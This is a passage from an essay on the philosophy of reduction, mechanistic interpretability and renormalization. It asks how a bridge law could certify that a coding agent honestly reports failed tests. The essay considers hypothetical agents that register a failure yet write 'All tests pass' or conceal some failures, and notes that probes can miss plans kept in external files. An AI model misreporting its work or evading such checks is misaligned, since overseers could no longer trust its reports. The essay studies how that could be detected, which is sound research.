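Anderson began with ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule with nitrogen at the tip and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen slips through the base and turns the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. Over time, the molecule therefore spends equal time in each form, as the symmetry of the laws of physics requires. Hydrogen phosphide, a similar molecule twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of the rate. Sugar molecules, with about 40 atoms, never invert, so each keeps its left- or right-handed form even though the laws favour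 neither. Anderson challenged his readers to predict the inversion of ammonia from quantum mechanics without first thinking of the pyramid. He also observed that physicists had all the fundamental laws needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before anyone did so.

Anderson and Butterfield can both be right, because a derivation can exist long before anyone finds it, and finding it may require a concept that is not obvious from the laws. Interpretability researchers have the weights but not the explanation, and they still need to find the network's equivalent of the pyramid. Anderson expected building up from the parts to be "all but impossible". He thought that analysis, which works down from the whole, could be fruitful, and mechanistic interpretability is analysis in this sense.

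### Explaining by mechanism

Biologists explain how the heart pumps blood by describing its parts (chambers and valves), their activities (contracting, opening and closing) and their organisation, which makes the blood flow one way. They rarely derive what an organ does from general laws. Philosophers such as William Bechtel and Carl Craver built on this practice to develop an account of explanation that rivals Nagel's. On their view, we explain why something happens by showing how it happens, and an explanation can be good even if it applies to only one kind of organism.

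Such an account needs a way to tell the parts of a mechanism from everything else nearby. Craver's test is mutual manipulability. A part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour, and if getting the whole system to perform the behaviour changes what the part does. For example, damage to the hippocampus, a region of the brain, makes a rat worse at navigating a maze, and putting the rat in a maze changes the activity of its hippocampus. Stopping a person's heart would stop them reading, but having them read barely changes their heartbeat, so the heart is not part of the mechanism for reading.

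For the coding agent, a researcher might suspect that some direction in the activations carries the information that a test has failed. If so, deleting that direction should change what the agent reports, and giving the agent a failed test to report should make the direction active. A successful probe provides only the second kind of evidence. One problem with this two-part test is that making the whole agent do something already involves making its parts do things, so the two manipulations are less separate than the test implies.

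Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should study large networks as biologists study organisms, by breaking a behaviour into simpler functions, finding the part of the network that performs each one, and putting the parts back together to see whether they work. Their main example is a circuit for detecting curves in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Chris Olah and colleagues found that neurons in the network's early layers respond to small edges, later neurons combine these into lines and rough curves, and others combine those into curves. The circuit spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters.

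The researchers then tried to disprove their account. The neurons might have been responding to particular curved objects, so the team tested them with artificial curves and found that the curves' colour and fill made no difference. Finally, they set the weights of a new circuit by hand, following their description, and it responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, and it is better evidence than a picture of what most strongly activates each neuron.

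Knowing such a mechanism can also reveal failures that ordinary testing misses. Kästner and Crook describe CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, which classified an apple as a phone when it had a label reading "phone" stuck on it. Researchers found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and similar ones easy to predict. Kästner and Crook concede that knowing a mechanism will not let us predict precisely everything a model does in society, but argue that such knowledge generalises better than explanations of single outputs.

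*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily* faithful, over a given range of inputs, to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. For example, if two programs sort lists into the same order by different methods, a description of the first would be behaviourally faithful to the second without explaining how the second one works. For a safety claim, this difference matters most on new inputs, where two methods that agreed in every test may give different outputs.

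Ayonrinde and Jaburi also describe limits to these explanations. The explanations cover the model but not the sampling and tools that turn it into a coding agent. An explanation in terms of low-level parts may be hard to turn into a higher-level one. The whole project also depends on a conjecture, which they do not prove, that people can come to understand most of the concepts important to a model's behaviour.

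Mechanistic explanations still need bridge laws. "This neuron detects curves" is one, since it connects an ordinary term to a pattern of activations. Olah's team could check it because anyone can see whether an image contains a curve. Someone looking at the coding agent's situation can see whether a test failed, but not whether the agent believes it failed.

### A bridge law for honest reporting

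Suppose one test has failed. Let *a* stand for the agent's activations while it writes its report, and *r* for the report itself. A bridge law for "reports the failed test honestly" would have roughly this form:

The agent reports the failure honestly ⇔ φ(a) and M(r) and not χ(a)

φ(*a*) is the condition that the activations meet exactly when the agent takes the test to have failed. M(*r*) is true if the report tells the developer about the failure. χ(*a*) is the condition that the activations meet exactly when the agent is aiming to give the developer a false belief about the failure. An agent that misreads the log and writes "All tests pass" meets neither φ nor χ, so its report is wrong but not a lie. One that registers the failure and writes the same words meets φ and fails M.

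M concerns the text of the report, and people or another model can usually judge it. The missing pieces are φ and χ. If an agent has anything that deserves to be called a belief or an aim, and its internals settle what that is, supervenience guarantees that some such conditions exist. It gives no help in finding them. In the simplest case, φ would name a layer, a position in the text, a direction *d* and a threshold θ, and would read "*d* · *a* is greater than θ". The true condition could be far more complicated, but to be usable it would have to meet several demands:

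- It must not mention the report. "The state that leads to honest reports" would make the derivation circular.
- It must allow the agent to be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following Jacqueline Harding, require that a representation be able to misrepresent, so φ has to track what the agent takes to be true even when the log shows otherwise.
- It must hold throughout the circumstances that the claim covers, including untested ones. The probes that Herrmann and Levinstein examined stopped working when sentences contained "not", so they would fail here.
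- It must be short enough for someone to derive something from it.

χ has to meet the same demands, and is probably harder to find, because researchers have fewer examples in which they already know what a model was aiming at.

Given φ, someone could try to derive two results from the weights. The first is that when the log shows a failed test, φ(*a*) holds with a probability of at least 0.995. The second is that when the log shows a failed test and φ(*a*) holds, the report mentions the failure with a probability of at least 0.995. Together they imply that the agent mentions at least 0.995 × 0.995, or about 99%, of failed tests, which is the factual claim about the agent. They also imply that the agent fails to register at most 0.5% of the failures and leaves out at most 0.5% of those it has registered. Any outright lies about a failure would be among those omissions. The 99% figure alone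 doesn't imply these limits, because an agent that registered every failure and concealed 1% of them would also mention 99%.

| | Ideal gas | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-level laws | Newton's laws for the particles | The arithmetic of each layer, with the trained weights |
| Extra assumptions | Collisions lose no energy; no direction is special | How tokens are sampled, what the tools do, which situations arise |
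| Bridge law | ⟨E⟩ = (3/2)kT | The agent takes the test to have failed ⇔ φ(a) |
| Derived law | pV = nkT | The agent mentions at least 99% of failed tests |
| Independent support for the bridge law | Thermometers; the argument about the piston | Whether the state changes with the evidence and stays put when the stakes change |

The agent compares worst with the gas in the last row of the table. Physicists could measure temperature before they knew about molecules, and the piston gave them a reason to expect mean kinetic energy to behave like temperature. We have no comparable instrument for measuring what an agent takes to be true. The nearest substitute is to vary the evidence and the stakes, as Friedman and Duede recommend for telling belief from acceptance, and see whether φ changes with the evidence but not with the stakes.

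If such a bridge law held up, evidence about one level would also bear on the other. Tešić explains that in a successful reduction, evidence for the lower-level theory should also support the higher-level one, and vice versa. Finding that a component reliably passes information about failed tests to the final report would then be a reason to trust the agent on tasks nobody had tried, and a run of unexplained false reports would be a reason to doubt the account of the component.

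The agent's bridge law would also be much narrower than the one for gases. Mean kinetic energy gives the temperature of both helium and nitrogen, but *d* is a direction in one network's activations. After the developer retrains the model, someone would have to check whether *d* still carries the same information, or find a new φ.

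## When different mechanisms produce the same behaviour

A bridge law that holds for one system may fail for another that behaves in the same way. In the 1960s and 1970s, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor argued that psychology does not reduce to neuroscience because different lower-level arrangements can produce the same higher-level property, which is known as multiple realization. Most philosophers of mind came to agree. If the argument works for pain and hunger in animals, it should also work for honesty in language models, which developers keep retraining and replacing.

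### The argument

Putnam (1975) argued against the theory that pain is a state of the brain in *The nature of mental states*, an essay first published in 1967. He said a defender of the theory would have to find a physical and chemical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses are all in when they feel pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. He allowed that evolution might have produced such a state, since octopuses and mammals evolved almost identical eyes from different kinds of cells. But the theory was meant to cover every mental state, so one counterexample would refute it, and he thought it overwhelmingly probable that some state, perhaps hunger, has a different physical basis in an octopus and a mammal. He proposed instead that pain is a functional state, defined by its connections to inputs, outputs and other states, whatever it is made of.

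Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to every science above physics. One of his examples was Gresham's law in economics, that bad money drives out good. Every monetary exchange is a physical event, but some exchanges involve strings of wampum, some dollar bills and some a signature on a cheque. A physical description that covered them all would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of unlike conditions joined by "or". Applied to coding agents, the argument runs as follows:

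1. To reduce a higher-level law, one needs a bridge law for each of its terms, and the bridge law must connect the term to a kind of thing that appears in lower-level laws.
2. Networks with very different internals can all take a test to have failed.
3. The only lower-level condition that holds in exactly these cases is therefore an open-ended list: φ₁ in one network, or φ₂ in another, and so on, including networks that nobody has built yet.
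4. A list of unlike conditions joined by "or" is not a kind and cannot appear in a law.
5. "Takes the test to have failed" therefore has no bridge law, and any science that uses the term remains autonomous.

Fodor defended the ban on "or" with an example. It is a law that sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates, and it is a law that friction causes heat. He denied that it is also a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrates or heat, even though that statement is true.

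He accepted that every event is physical and that a lower-level science could explain how it came about. He thought the real purpose of reduction was to explain the mechanisms by which events come to obey higher-level laws, and that this could succeed however varied the mechanisms were. The mechanisms would also explain exceptions to those laws. Suppose that agents which register a failed test nearly always mention it, but one network registers failures in a way that has no influence on its reports. Only an account of that network's internals would explain why it doesn't mention them.

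Autonomy in Fodor's sense therefore gives no reason to ignore mechanisms. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (McGrath and Russin, 2024) illustrates this with chess. People can play chess with coconuts in the sand, so no physical property makes something a pawn. But someone working out the rules by watching a game could learn a lot from seeing that the front-row pieces are all the same size and shape. Similarly, a network's internals can reveal what it is doing even if other networks do it differently.

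### Whether a law can contain "or"

Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, wrote out the derivation that Fodor refused to count as a reduction. *P* and *Q* are higher-level properties, and each *A* and *B* is one of their realizers:

Suppose P is true if and only if at least one of A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ is true, and Q is true if and only if at least one of B₁, B₂, …, Bₙ is true. If each Aᵢ implies the corresponding Bᵢ, then P implies Q.

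Sober sees no reason why the word "or" should stop the premises from explaining a conclusion that follows from them. Familiar laws contain implicit lists too. For example, the law that water at a certain pressure boils above 100 °C covers 101 °C, 102 °C and so on. Sober accepts that the same process boils the water at each of these temperatures, whereas Fodor's realizers work in different ways, but he thinks it remains unclear why this difference would stop a list from being part of a law. He adds that if the list is open-ended only because we do not yet know all the realizers, that has no bearing on whether a reduction is possible in principle.

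Butterfield also denies that multiple realization causes trouble for reduction, which is consistent with his view that a definition can be a million pages long. Even temperature, the standard example of a successful reduction, is multiply realized. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* points out that temperature is mean kinetic energy in a gas but something different in a solid, whose molecules can only vibrate in place, and that even a vacuum with no molecules can have a temperature. In a single container of gas, countless combinations of positions and speeds give the same temperature.

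These replies show that multiple realization does not make reduction impossible. They are less useful to someone certifying an agent, who needs either the list of realizers or a way to do without one. Physicists don't need a list for a gas because all the combinations of molecular motions that realize a given temperature have the same mean kinetic energy, a quantity that mechanics already uses. We know of no such quantity shared by all the networks that judge that a test has failed.

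Sober's treatment of probabilistic laws is of more practical use. If *P* has two realizers, then

Pr(Q | P) = Pr(Q | A₁) × Pr(A₁ | P) + Pr(Q | A₂) × Pr(A₂ | P)

The higher-level probability is an average, weighted by how often each realizer occurs. Sober imagines that cigarette smoke always contains one of two carcinogens, one more dangerous than the other. A smoker's risk then depends on which one they inhaled, and the general statistic about smoking leaves this out.

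The same could happen inside a coding agent. Suppose it has two mechanisms for registering failed tests, and it mentions 99.9% of the failures registered by the first and 90% of those registered by the second. If the first handles 95% of failures, the agent mentions 99.4% overall. If a new type of project splits failures evenly between the two, the figure drops to about 95%, although neither mechanism has changed. Someone could anticipate this drop from knowing about both mechanisms, but not from the 99.4% figure alone.

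### Whether the realizers really differ

Other critics question whether mental states have such varied realizers. Bechtel and Mundale (1999), in *Multiple realizability revisited*, observe that neuroscientists use psychological measures and comparisons between species to map the brain, which would be strange if the same mental state had a different basis in each species. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also accuse their opponents of describing mental states coarsely but brains finely. People who call hunger the same state in a human and an octopus ignore many differences in behaviour, yet count the two brains as different because of small differences in anatomy. Bechtel and Mundale argue that mental states and brain states match up when both are described at the same grain.

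Lawrence Shapiro argues that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one are not two realizations of a corkscrew, because the difference in metal does not affect how they remove corks. If two devices do differ in ways that matter to the job, he argues, they have so little in common that they hardly belong to one kind. Thomas Polger similarly holds that other species have mental states that resemble ours but are not the same. *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* reports that Polger and Shapiro later argued together that the burden of proof lies with those who believe in multiple realization. The article itself argues that the more complex a function is, the fewer physical systems can perform it, but it accepts multiple realization more readily for very specific abilities. Mentioning failed tests is a very specific ability, so by this reasoning we should expect networks to have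 several ways of doing it.

Some differences between networks are as trivial as the metal a corkscrew is made of. If someone renumbers the neurons in an MLP layer and moves their incoming and outgoing weights to match, the weight tables change but the network computes the same thing. Other differences matter. One agent might note each failed test as it happens, while another rereads the log when it writes its report. Both would report failures reliably in short sessions, but the second would start to miss some once the log became too long to fit in the model's input. Shapiro could say, perhaps rightly, that the two agents were never doing the same thing, but nobody could have known that from their reports in short sessions, so the developer would still have to look for the difference.

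### Reducing one network at a time

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepted that mental states have many realizers but, unlike Fodor, concluded that there can be no single science of pain, only a separate one for each type of creature. He compared pain to jade, which turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If the millions of green jade samples ever observed all turned out to be jadeite, they would give us no reason to think that nephrite is green. Similarly, if sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious, we should not expect the same of Martians whose brains work differently.

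If Kim is right, a thousand honest reports from one model are poor evidence about another model that works differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Ned Block replied that some properties of a mental state are products of selection and carry over from one realizer to another, and only those that stem from the peculiarities of a realizer do not. Training is also a kind of selection, so if two developers train their agents to mention failed tests, we can expect both agents to do so in situations like those in training, however differently they work. In unfamiliar situations, their behaviour may depend on the peculiarities of each mechanism, and Kim's warning still applies there.

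In place of a general reduction, Kim proposed local ones, whose bridge laws apply only to systems with a particular structure:

If a system has structure S, then it is in mental state M ⇔ it is in physical state P.

One objection to local reduction is that even a single species may be too varied for it, because people's brains differ and also change with age and injury. Kim replied that if the differences were large enough, the groups might become too small to be worth studying, but each person's psychology would still reduce to that person's own neurobiology. Block objected that local reductions do not explain what all pains have in common. Kim answered that pains may share only the pattern of causes and effects by which we define pain.

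Local reduction is the most useful of these replies for AI, and it suits language models better than it suits people. All the running copies of a model have the same weights, so S can be "has exactly these weights", and a bridge law for one copy would hold for millions of conversations. A developer who wants to certify an agent need not know what honest networks have in common.

The reduction is no longer established once the weights change, and a successor with a different design might need an entirely new one. The developer would therefore have to repeat this work for each release unless it could show that the old account still applied.

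### Backups inside one network

A local reduction is simplest if the network has only one mechanism for the behaviour. Kim allowed for several mechanisms within a single creature, in which case P becomes a list. The philosopher Terence Horgan went further, suggesting that mental states might be "radically multiply realizable" even in one person's brain at a single moment.

In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported a related effect in a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla. They used two methods to measure how much each layer contributed when the model recalled a fact. Since every layer adds its output to the residual stream, they could calculate how much a layer's own output raised the answer's score. They also removed the layer, ran the rest of the model and measured how far the score fell. The two results often differed. Some layers directly raised the score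 by a large amount, but removing them lowered it by much less, because later layers changed what they did and typically restored about 70% of the loss. If a layer directly added 10 points, removing it would lower the score by only about 3.

The researchers found two causes. When they removed one attention layer, a later one could compensate for part of the loss. Some of the last MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less when an earlier layer was missing. The model had learned to compensate even though it was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages it to develop backups.

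Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda followed this up in 2024 by removing single attention heads from models of several families and sizes as they processed ordinary text. The models again repaired some of the damage, but the amount varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes the repair more than made up for the damage. Part of the repair came from the final rescaling step, which amplifies the remaining output when a component's output is missing. Self-repair is therefore common, but it does not always mean that the network has a backup mechanism.

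Self-repair complicates the test of mutual manipulability, in which a researcher changes a part to see whether the behaviour changes. If a researcher deletes the direction that seems to represent "a test has failed" and the agent still reports the failure, the agent may have relied on that direction until it was deleted and a backup took over. For the same reason, removing a component that causes false reports might not stop them.

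A local reduction is still possible here, because the backup mechanisms are also in the weights and a list of two or three mechanisms is short enough to use. Nobody removes layers in ordinary use, so a backup that becomes active only after damage matters more for the researcher's experiments than for the agent's users. Local reduction would be seriously difficult if a network used a different mechanism for nearly every type of task, but experiments on self-repair do not show that this happens.

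### Whether separately trained networks agree

A developer could avoid much of the work of repeating local reductions if separately trained networks learned the same mechanisms. Interpretability researchers often call this idea universality, but *recurrence* is a safer name, because physicists use "universality" to mean nearly the opposite, that different details produce the same large-scale behaviour. Recurrence would help reduction directly, since one bridge law could apply to many networks. Universality in the physicist's sense would be a case of multiple realization, and would help only if we could also explain why the details don't matter.

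In 2023, Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda tested whether the same mechanism recurs across small networks trained to combine the elements of a mathematical group. The rotations and reflections of a square form a group, for example, because doing one after another always gives the same result as some single rotation or reflection. Mathematicians can represent each element as a matrix, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. The researchers concluded that their networks had all learned a method based on these representations. But a group has several representations, and the networks varied unpredictably in which ones they used and the order in which they learned them. Whether the networks have "the same mechanism" therefore depends on the grain of description, as Bechtel and Mundale would expect.

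Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, developed a way to test whether two networks use the same algorithm without first working out what the algorithm is. They make altered versions of each network, changing only components that do not affect how it performs the task. Then they compare internal representations, judging two sets to be similar if a linear transformation can turn one into the other. If networks 1 and 2 use different algorithms, network 1 should resemble its own altered version more than it resembles network 2. If they use the same algorithm, network 2 should be the closer of the two about half the time.

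Each round makes this comparison once from each network's side. With *s* as the number of times a network was closer to its own altered version over *n* rounds, the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Two networks that always resemble their own versions more closely have *s* = 2*n* and a congruity of 0. If each comparison is equally likely to go either way, *s* is about *n* and the congruity is close to 1.

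Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they had chosen. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list before checking it and two that look for duplicates by counting, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so an observer could have learned little from their answers about which algorithm they used. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Different sorting algorithms had an average congruity of 0.43 with each other but only 0.01 with the counting algorithms, so the score also reflected how closely related two algorithms were.

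The next test used two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, ranging from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that two GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task, while Pythia models of all sizes use another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. Two of the smaller Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not fully explain why.

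These results support both sides of the argument over multiple realization. GPT-2 and Pythia use different mechanisms for the same simple task, as Putnam and Fodor would have predicted. But within a family, the mechanism stayed much the same even in models many times larger, so for this task, studying the smallest Pythia model could be enough to explain the largest. A developer might use a similar test to check whether an explanation of one coding agent still holds for its successor.

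The method would be harder to apply to honest reporting than to completing a sentence. To make the altered versions of the language models, Sun and Toneva had to know which components lay outside the circuit, which they learned from earlier research. For honest reporting, someone would first have to find the relevant circuit in both agents. A high score would also apply only to the kinds of input compared, and the sentence task used 200 similar sentences. Sun and Toneva also cite work showing that one circuit can fit several algorithms.

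### When the structure itself changes

The MoSSAIC critique (short for "management of AI risks in a substrate-sensitive manner") applies multiple realization to AI safety research as a whole. It challenges the "causal-mechanistic paradigm", the belief that researchers can divide an AI system into causal parts and use them to explain precisely what it does. MoSSAIC argues that this kind of research makes two assumptions. The first, *fixity of structure*, is that as AI systems become more capable, their structure will remain stable enough for researchers' techniques to keep working. The second, *reliability of extrapolation*, is that researchers can reliably use what they know of this structure to make claims about safety.

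Mechanisms may not stay fixed, because new designs can change them. Researchers who wanted to study Mamba, an alternative to the transformer that updates a running state as it reads, had to adapt their tools, even though Mamba's computation is mathematically equivalent to a form of attention. The software around a model can also change. A developer might have excellent probes for a model's goals, then connect the model to a system that stores plans in external files, where the probes cannot detect them. More speculatively, AI systems might modify themselves or design successors that people do not understand.

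The mechanism may also lie outside the parts that researchers think to examine. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used a search process modelled on evolution to design a circuit on a chip that could tell two tones apart. Some parts of the circuit were not connected to the path from input to output, but the circuit still needed them because it relied on electromagnetic effects between neighbouring parts of the chip.

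Most of the threats to fixity leave a local reduction intact, because it applies only to systems with structure S, not to their successors. But they make local reductions more work, since each new design requires new tools and experiments. External files are less of a problem than they seem, because the developer can include them in S, and a plan in a text file is usually easier to read than one in a network's activations. A system that kept changing its own weights would be much harder to handle, since its structure could change before anyone had finished explaining it.

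The doubt about extrapolation is more serious, because it applies even to a single network whose weights never change. Research on monitoring models' internals shows that their activations can vary widely while their behaviour stays the same. A condition φ that matches every known case in which an agent registers a failed test may therefore miss other cases in the same agent. Kim's argument implies that some complete condition exists for each structure, but not that researchers have found it. A developer who has checked φ against 10,000 test logs could be like someone with 10,000 samples of jade that all happen to be jadeite. More logs of the same kind would not help. The developer would have to show from the weights that the agent cannot register a failure in any other way, at least in the circumstances the claim covers.

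## Coarse-graining and universality in statistical physics

A property with many different realizations would be much easier to reduce if we could show that the differences between them do not matter. Physicists have shown this for magnets and fluids close to certain phase transitions, where a material changes from one form to another. Near these transitions, the same numbers describe how the properties of materials made of different molecules change, which physicists call universality. They explain it with the renormalization group, a method of repeatedly coarse-graining a description and tracking how the interaction strengths change.

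### A chain of magnetic spins

The easiest case to work through by hand is the one-dimensional Ising model, a row of tiny magnets called spins. Each spin *s* points up (+1) or down (−1) and interacts only with its two neighbours. If there is no external magnetic field, the probability of an arrangement is proportional to a product with one factor for each neighbouring pair:

probability ∝ e^(K s₁s₂) × e^(K s₂s₃) × e^(K s₃s₄) × …

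The coupling *K* is the interaction strength divided by the product of Boltzmann's constant and the temperature, so cooling the chain raises *K*. If *K* is 1, a pair that agrees contributes a factor of 2.72 and a pair that disagrees contributes 0.37.

Suppose we only want to know about every second spin. Singh and Singh (2024), in *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains*, work through the calculation for three spins. To remove the middle spin, s₂, they add up the factors for its two possible values:

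e^(K(s₁ + s₃)) + e^(−K(s₁ + s₃))

If the outer spins agree, this comes to e^(2K) + e^(−2K), or 7.52 when *K* is 1. If they disagree, both exponents are zero and the total is 2. The outer spins therefore favour agreement by 7.52 to 2, or 3.76 to 1, even though they do not interact directly. A direct coupling K′ between them would favour agreement by e^(2K′) to 1, and this ratio is 3.76 when K′ is 0.66. For any starting coupling, the same steps give

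e^(2K′) = (e^(2K) + e^(−2K)) / 2

which is equivalent to

tanh K′ = (tanh K)²

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh *K*, rises from 0 towards 1 as *K* increases from 0. In a long chain, it is the correlation between neighbours, which is how often they agree minus how often they disagree. When *K* is 1, neighbours agree 88% of the time and disagree 12%, so their correlation is 0.76. Two spins with one between them agree if both neighbouring pairs agree or both disagree, which happens 0.88² + 0.12², or 79%, of the time. Their correlation is 0.58, the square of 0.76.

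The remaining spins form a chain of the same type, with half as many spins and a weaker coupling. *Introduction to renormalization* points out that their correlations with one another are exactly the same as before, so the coarser chain describes them accurately. We can keep removing every second spin in the same way.

| Steps taken | Spacing, in original spins | Coupling | How often neighbours agree |
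|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 88% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.66 | 79% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.35 | 67% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.11 | 56% |
| 4 | 16 | 0.01 | 51% |

A coupling that stays the same after a step is a *fixed point*. A number between 0 and 1 equals its own square only if it is 0 or 1, so the chain has just two fixed points. At *K* = 0, which corresponds to infinite temperature, the spins are independent. At infinite *K*, which corresponds to zero temperature, they all point the same way.

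MIT's *Position Space Renormalization Group* shows that the fixed point at *K* = 0 is stable and the one at infinite *K* is not. When *K* is small, each step makes it much smaller. When *K* is large, each step lowers it by about 0.35, so a *K* of 10 falls to 9.65, then 9.31, and is close to zero after 30 steps. By then, the spins that remain are each a billion original spins from the next. A very cold chain can therefore look ordered over hundreds of millions of spins and still be disordered over longer distances.

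This is why the chain has no phase transition at any temperature above zero. A transition would need a finite, nonzero critical coupling, above which couplings grow at each step and below which they shrink. The chain has no such coupling, so cooling it only increases the distance over which spins tend to line up.

MIT also reaches this conclusion without coarse-graining. The factors for a pair of spins form a two-by-two matrix, with e^K where the spins agree and e^(−K) where they disagree. In a long chain, the larger of the matrix's two eigenvalues, e^K + e^(−K), determines the large-scale behaviour. That behaviour could change abruptly only if the other eigenvalue, e^K − e^(−K), equalled the larger one, which happens only when *K* is infinite.

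### Relevant and irrelevant couplings

Spins on a square grid do have a phase transition. Below a critical temperature, most of them point the same way even without an external field. They are also harder to coarse-grain. Summing over alternate spins creates new interactions, according to a lecture from SLAC, a physics laboratory at Stanford, so a physicist must then track a growing list of couplings instead of a single *K*.

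*Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* (Butterfield and Bouatta, 2011) describes the general method, which represents each system as a point in a space. The space has one axis for every possible coupling, and others for quantities such as temperature and the external field. Each step of coarse-graining moves the point, and repeated steps trace a path called the flow.

Physicists can take a coarse-graining step in many ways. In a method Leo Kadanoff introduced, the physicist divides the grid into blocks of, say, nine spins, replaces each block with a single spin that points the way most of the nine do, and shrinks the new grid to the original spacing. Batterman (2017) notes in *Universality and RG Explanations* that the choice of averaging rule hardly matters.

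The flow for the square grid has a fixed point at a finite temperature. A grid at exactly the critical temperature flows into it. A slightly hotter grid approaches it and then veers off towards disorder, and a slightly cooler one veers off towards order. To find out which properties of a system matter here, physicists look at small deviations from the fixed point. If each step enlarges the unit of length by a factor *b*, then a suitably chosen deviation *u* changes as follows:

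u′ = b^y × u

If the exponent *y* is positive, the deviation grows and physicists call it *relevant*. If *y* is negative, the deviation shrinks and they call it *irrelevant*. If *y* is zero, it is *marginal*, and this calculation does not determine what happens to it. If *b* is 2, ten steps multiply a deviation with *y* = 1 by 1,024 and divide one with *y* = −1 by the same number. A tiny departure from the critical temperature can therefore dominate the large-scale behaviour, while a big difference in an irrelevant interaction nearly disappears.

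"Irrelevant" is a technical word here. An irrelevant coupling can still change the critical temperature itself, as well as what happens over short distances.

For the square grid, temperature and the external field are both relevant, with exponents of exactly 1 and 1.875. Approximate versions of the method do not always come close to these values. A simple approximation in the MIT OpenCourseWare notes gives 1.37 for the field exponent. A more elaborate one gives 1.053 for the temperature exponent, but the notes call this good agreement "probably accidental". The spin chain is unusual because every step is exact.

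### Why fluids and magnets share an exponent

Just below its critical temperature *T*c, a magnet's magnetisation *M* follows a power law:

M ∝ |τ|^β, where τ = (T − Tc) / Tc

The number β is one of several *critical exponents*, which describe how quickly quantities change near the critical point. A fluid obeys the same law if we replace the magnetisation with the difference in density between the liquid and its vapour. This difference shrinks as the fluid warms and disappears at the critical point, which is 647 K for water and 304 K for carbon dioxide. Batterman recounts that in 1945 E. A. Guggenheim took temperatures and densities for eight fluids and divided each figure by its value at that fluid's critical point. When he plotted the scaled temperatures against the scaled densities, the data for all eight fluids fell on a single curve.

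More surprisingly, fluids share β with uniaxial magnets, whose spins can point only in two opposite directions. The three-dimensional Ising model describes the critical points of both. *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* (Chang, Dommes and colleagues, 2024) calculates two of the model's other exponents, η = 0.0362976 and ν = 0.6299710, without coarse-graining, by finding which values satisfy a set of consistency conditions. The standard formula β = ν(1 + η)/2 then gives β ≈ 0.326. If we bring either material ten times closer to its critical temperature, the magnet's magnetisation or the fluid's density difference falls to about 47% of its previous value.

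The renormalization group explains why they match. Near a fixed point, β depends only on the number of dimensions, *d*, and the exponents of the two relevant deviations, *y*ₜ for temperature and *y*ₕ for the field:

β = (d − yₕ) / yₜ

For the square grid this gives (2 − 1.875) / 1, or 1/8, which is the exact value. In three dimensions, a fluid and a uniaxial magnet also have two relevant deviations each. In the fluid, a quantity that depends on pressure takes the place of the magnetic field. The other differences between the two systems are irrelevant in the technical sense, so they flow to the same fixed point when both are tuned to their critical points. Systems that share a fixed point in this way belong to the same *universality class*.

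According to *Taking Reductionism to the Limit* (Saatsi and Reutlinger, 2018), a system's universality class depends on the number of dimensions, the range of the interactions, and the symmetry of the order parameter. The order parameter is the quantity, such as magnetisation, that appears at the transition. Magnets whose spins can point in any direction differ from uniaxial magnets in both symmetry and critical exponents.

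Saatsi and Reutlinger also point out that mean-field theory, which physicists had before the renormalization group, predicted too much universality. It neglects fluctuations and makes β equal to 1/2 in any number of dimensions, which experiments and exact solutions showed to be wrong. The renormalization group explained why the exponents depend on dimension, symmetry and range, but not on other details.

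### Whether showing that details do not matter is a reduction

Batterman argues that an account built up from the molecules of each substance would not explain universality, which he compares to the pattern that rainbows share. The sizes and shapes of the raindrops might explain the spacing of the bands in one rainbow, but rainbows have the same pattern even though every shower has different drops. To explain the shared pattern, we would have to show that the differences between the drops do not affect it, and he doubts that any number of explanations of individual rainbows would show this.

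In his view, an explanation of universality has to show both that critical behaviour stays the same when the microscopic details change and why it depends on dimension and symmetry. He quotes the physicist Michael Fisher, who said that if a big enough computer solved the equations of quantum mechanics and produced the right exponent, "one would still have no understanding of why this was the case".

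This is a good argument against deriving the exponent separately for each substance, but reduction does not require separate derivations. The calculation for the spin chain is fully bottom-up, since it starts from the probabilities of individual arrangements and uses only arithmetic. It also shows that the initial strength of the coupling does not matter, because chains with any finite coupling end up at *K* = 0. One deduction can therefore cover a whole class of systems and show which of their differences do not affect the result.

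In *Reduction, Emergence and Renormalization*, Butterfield (2014) argues that renormalization provides a whole family of reductions, in Nagel's sense, for quantum field theories, which describe subatomic particles, whereas philosophers tend to think of explaining one event, law or at most one theory at a time. He thinks Nagel's account, broadly understood, also covers the phase transitions that Batterman discusses.

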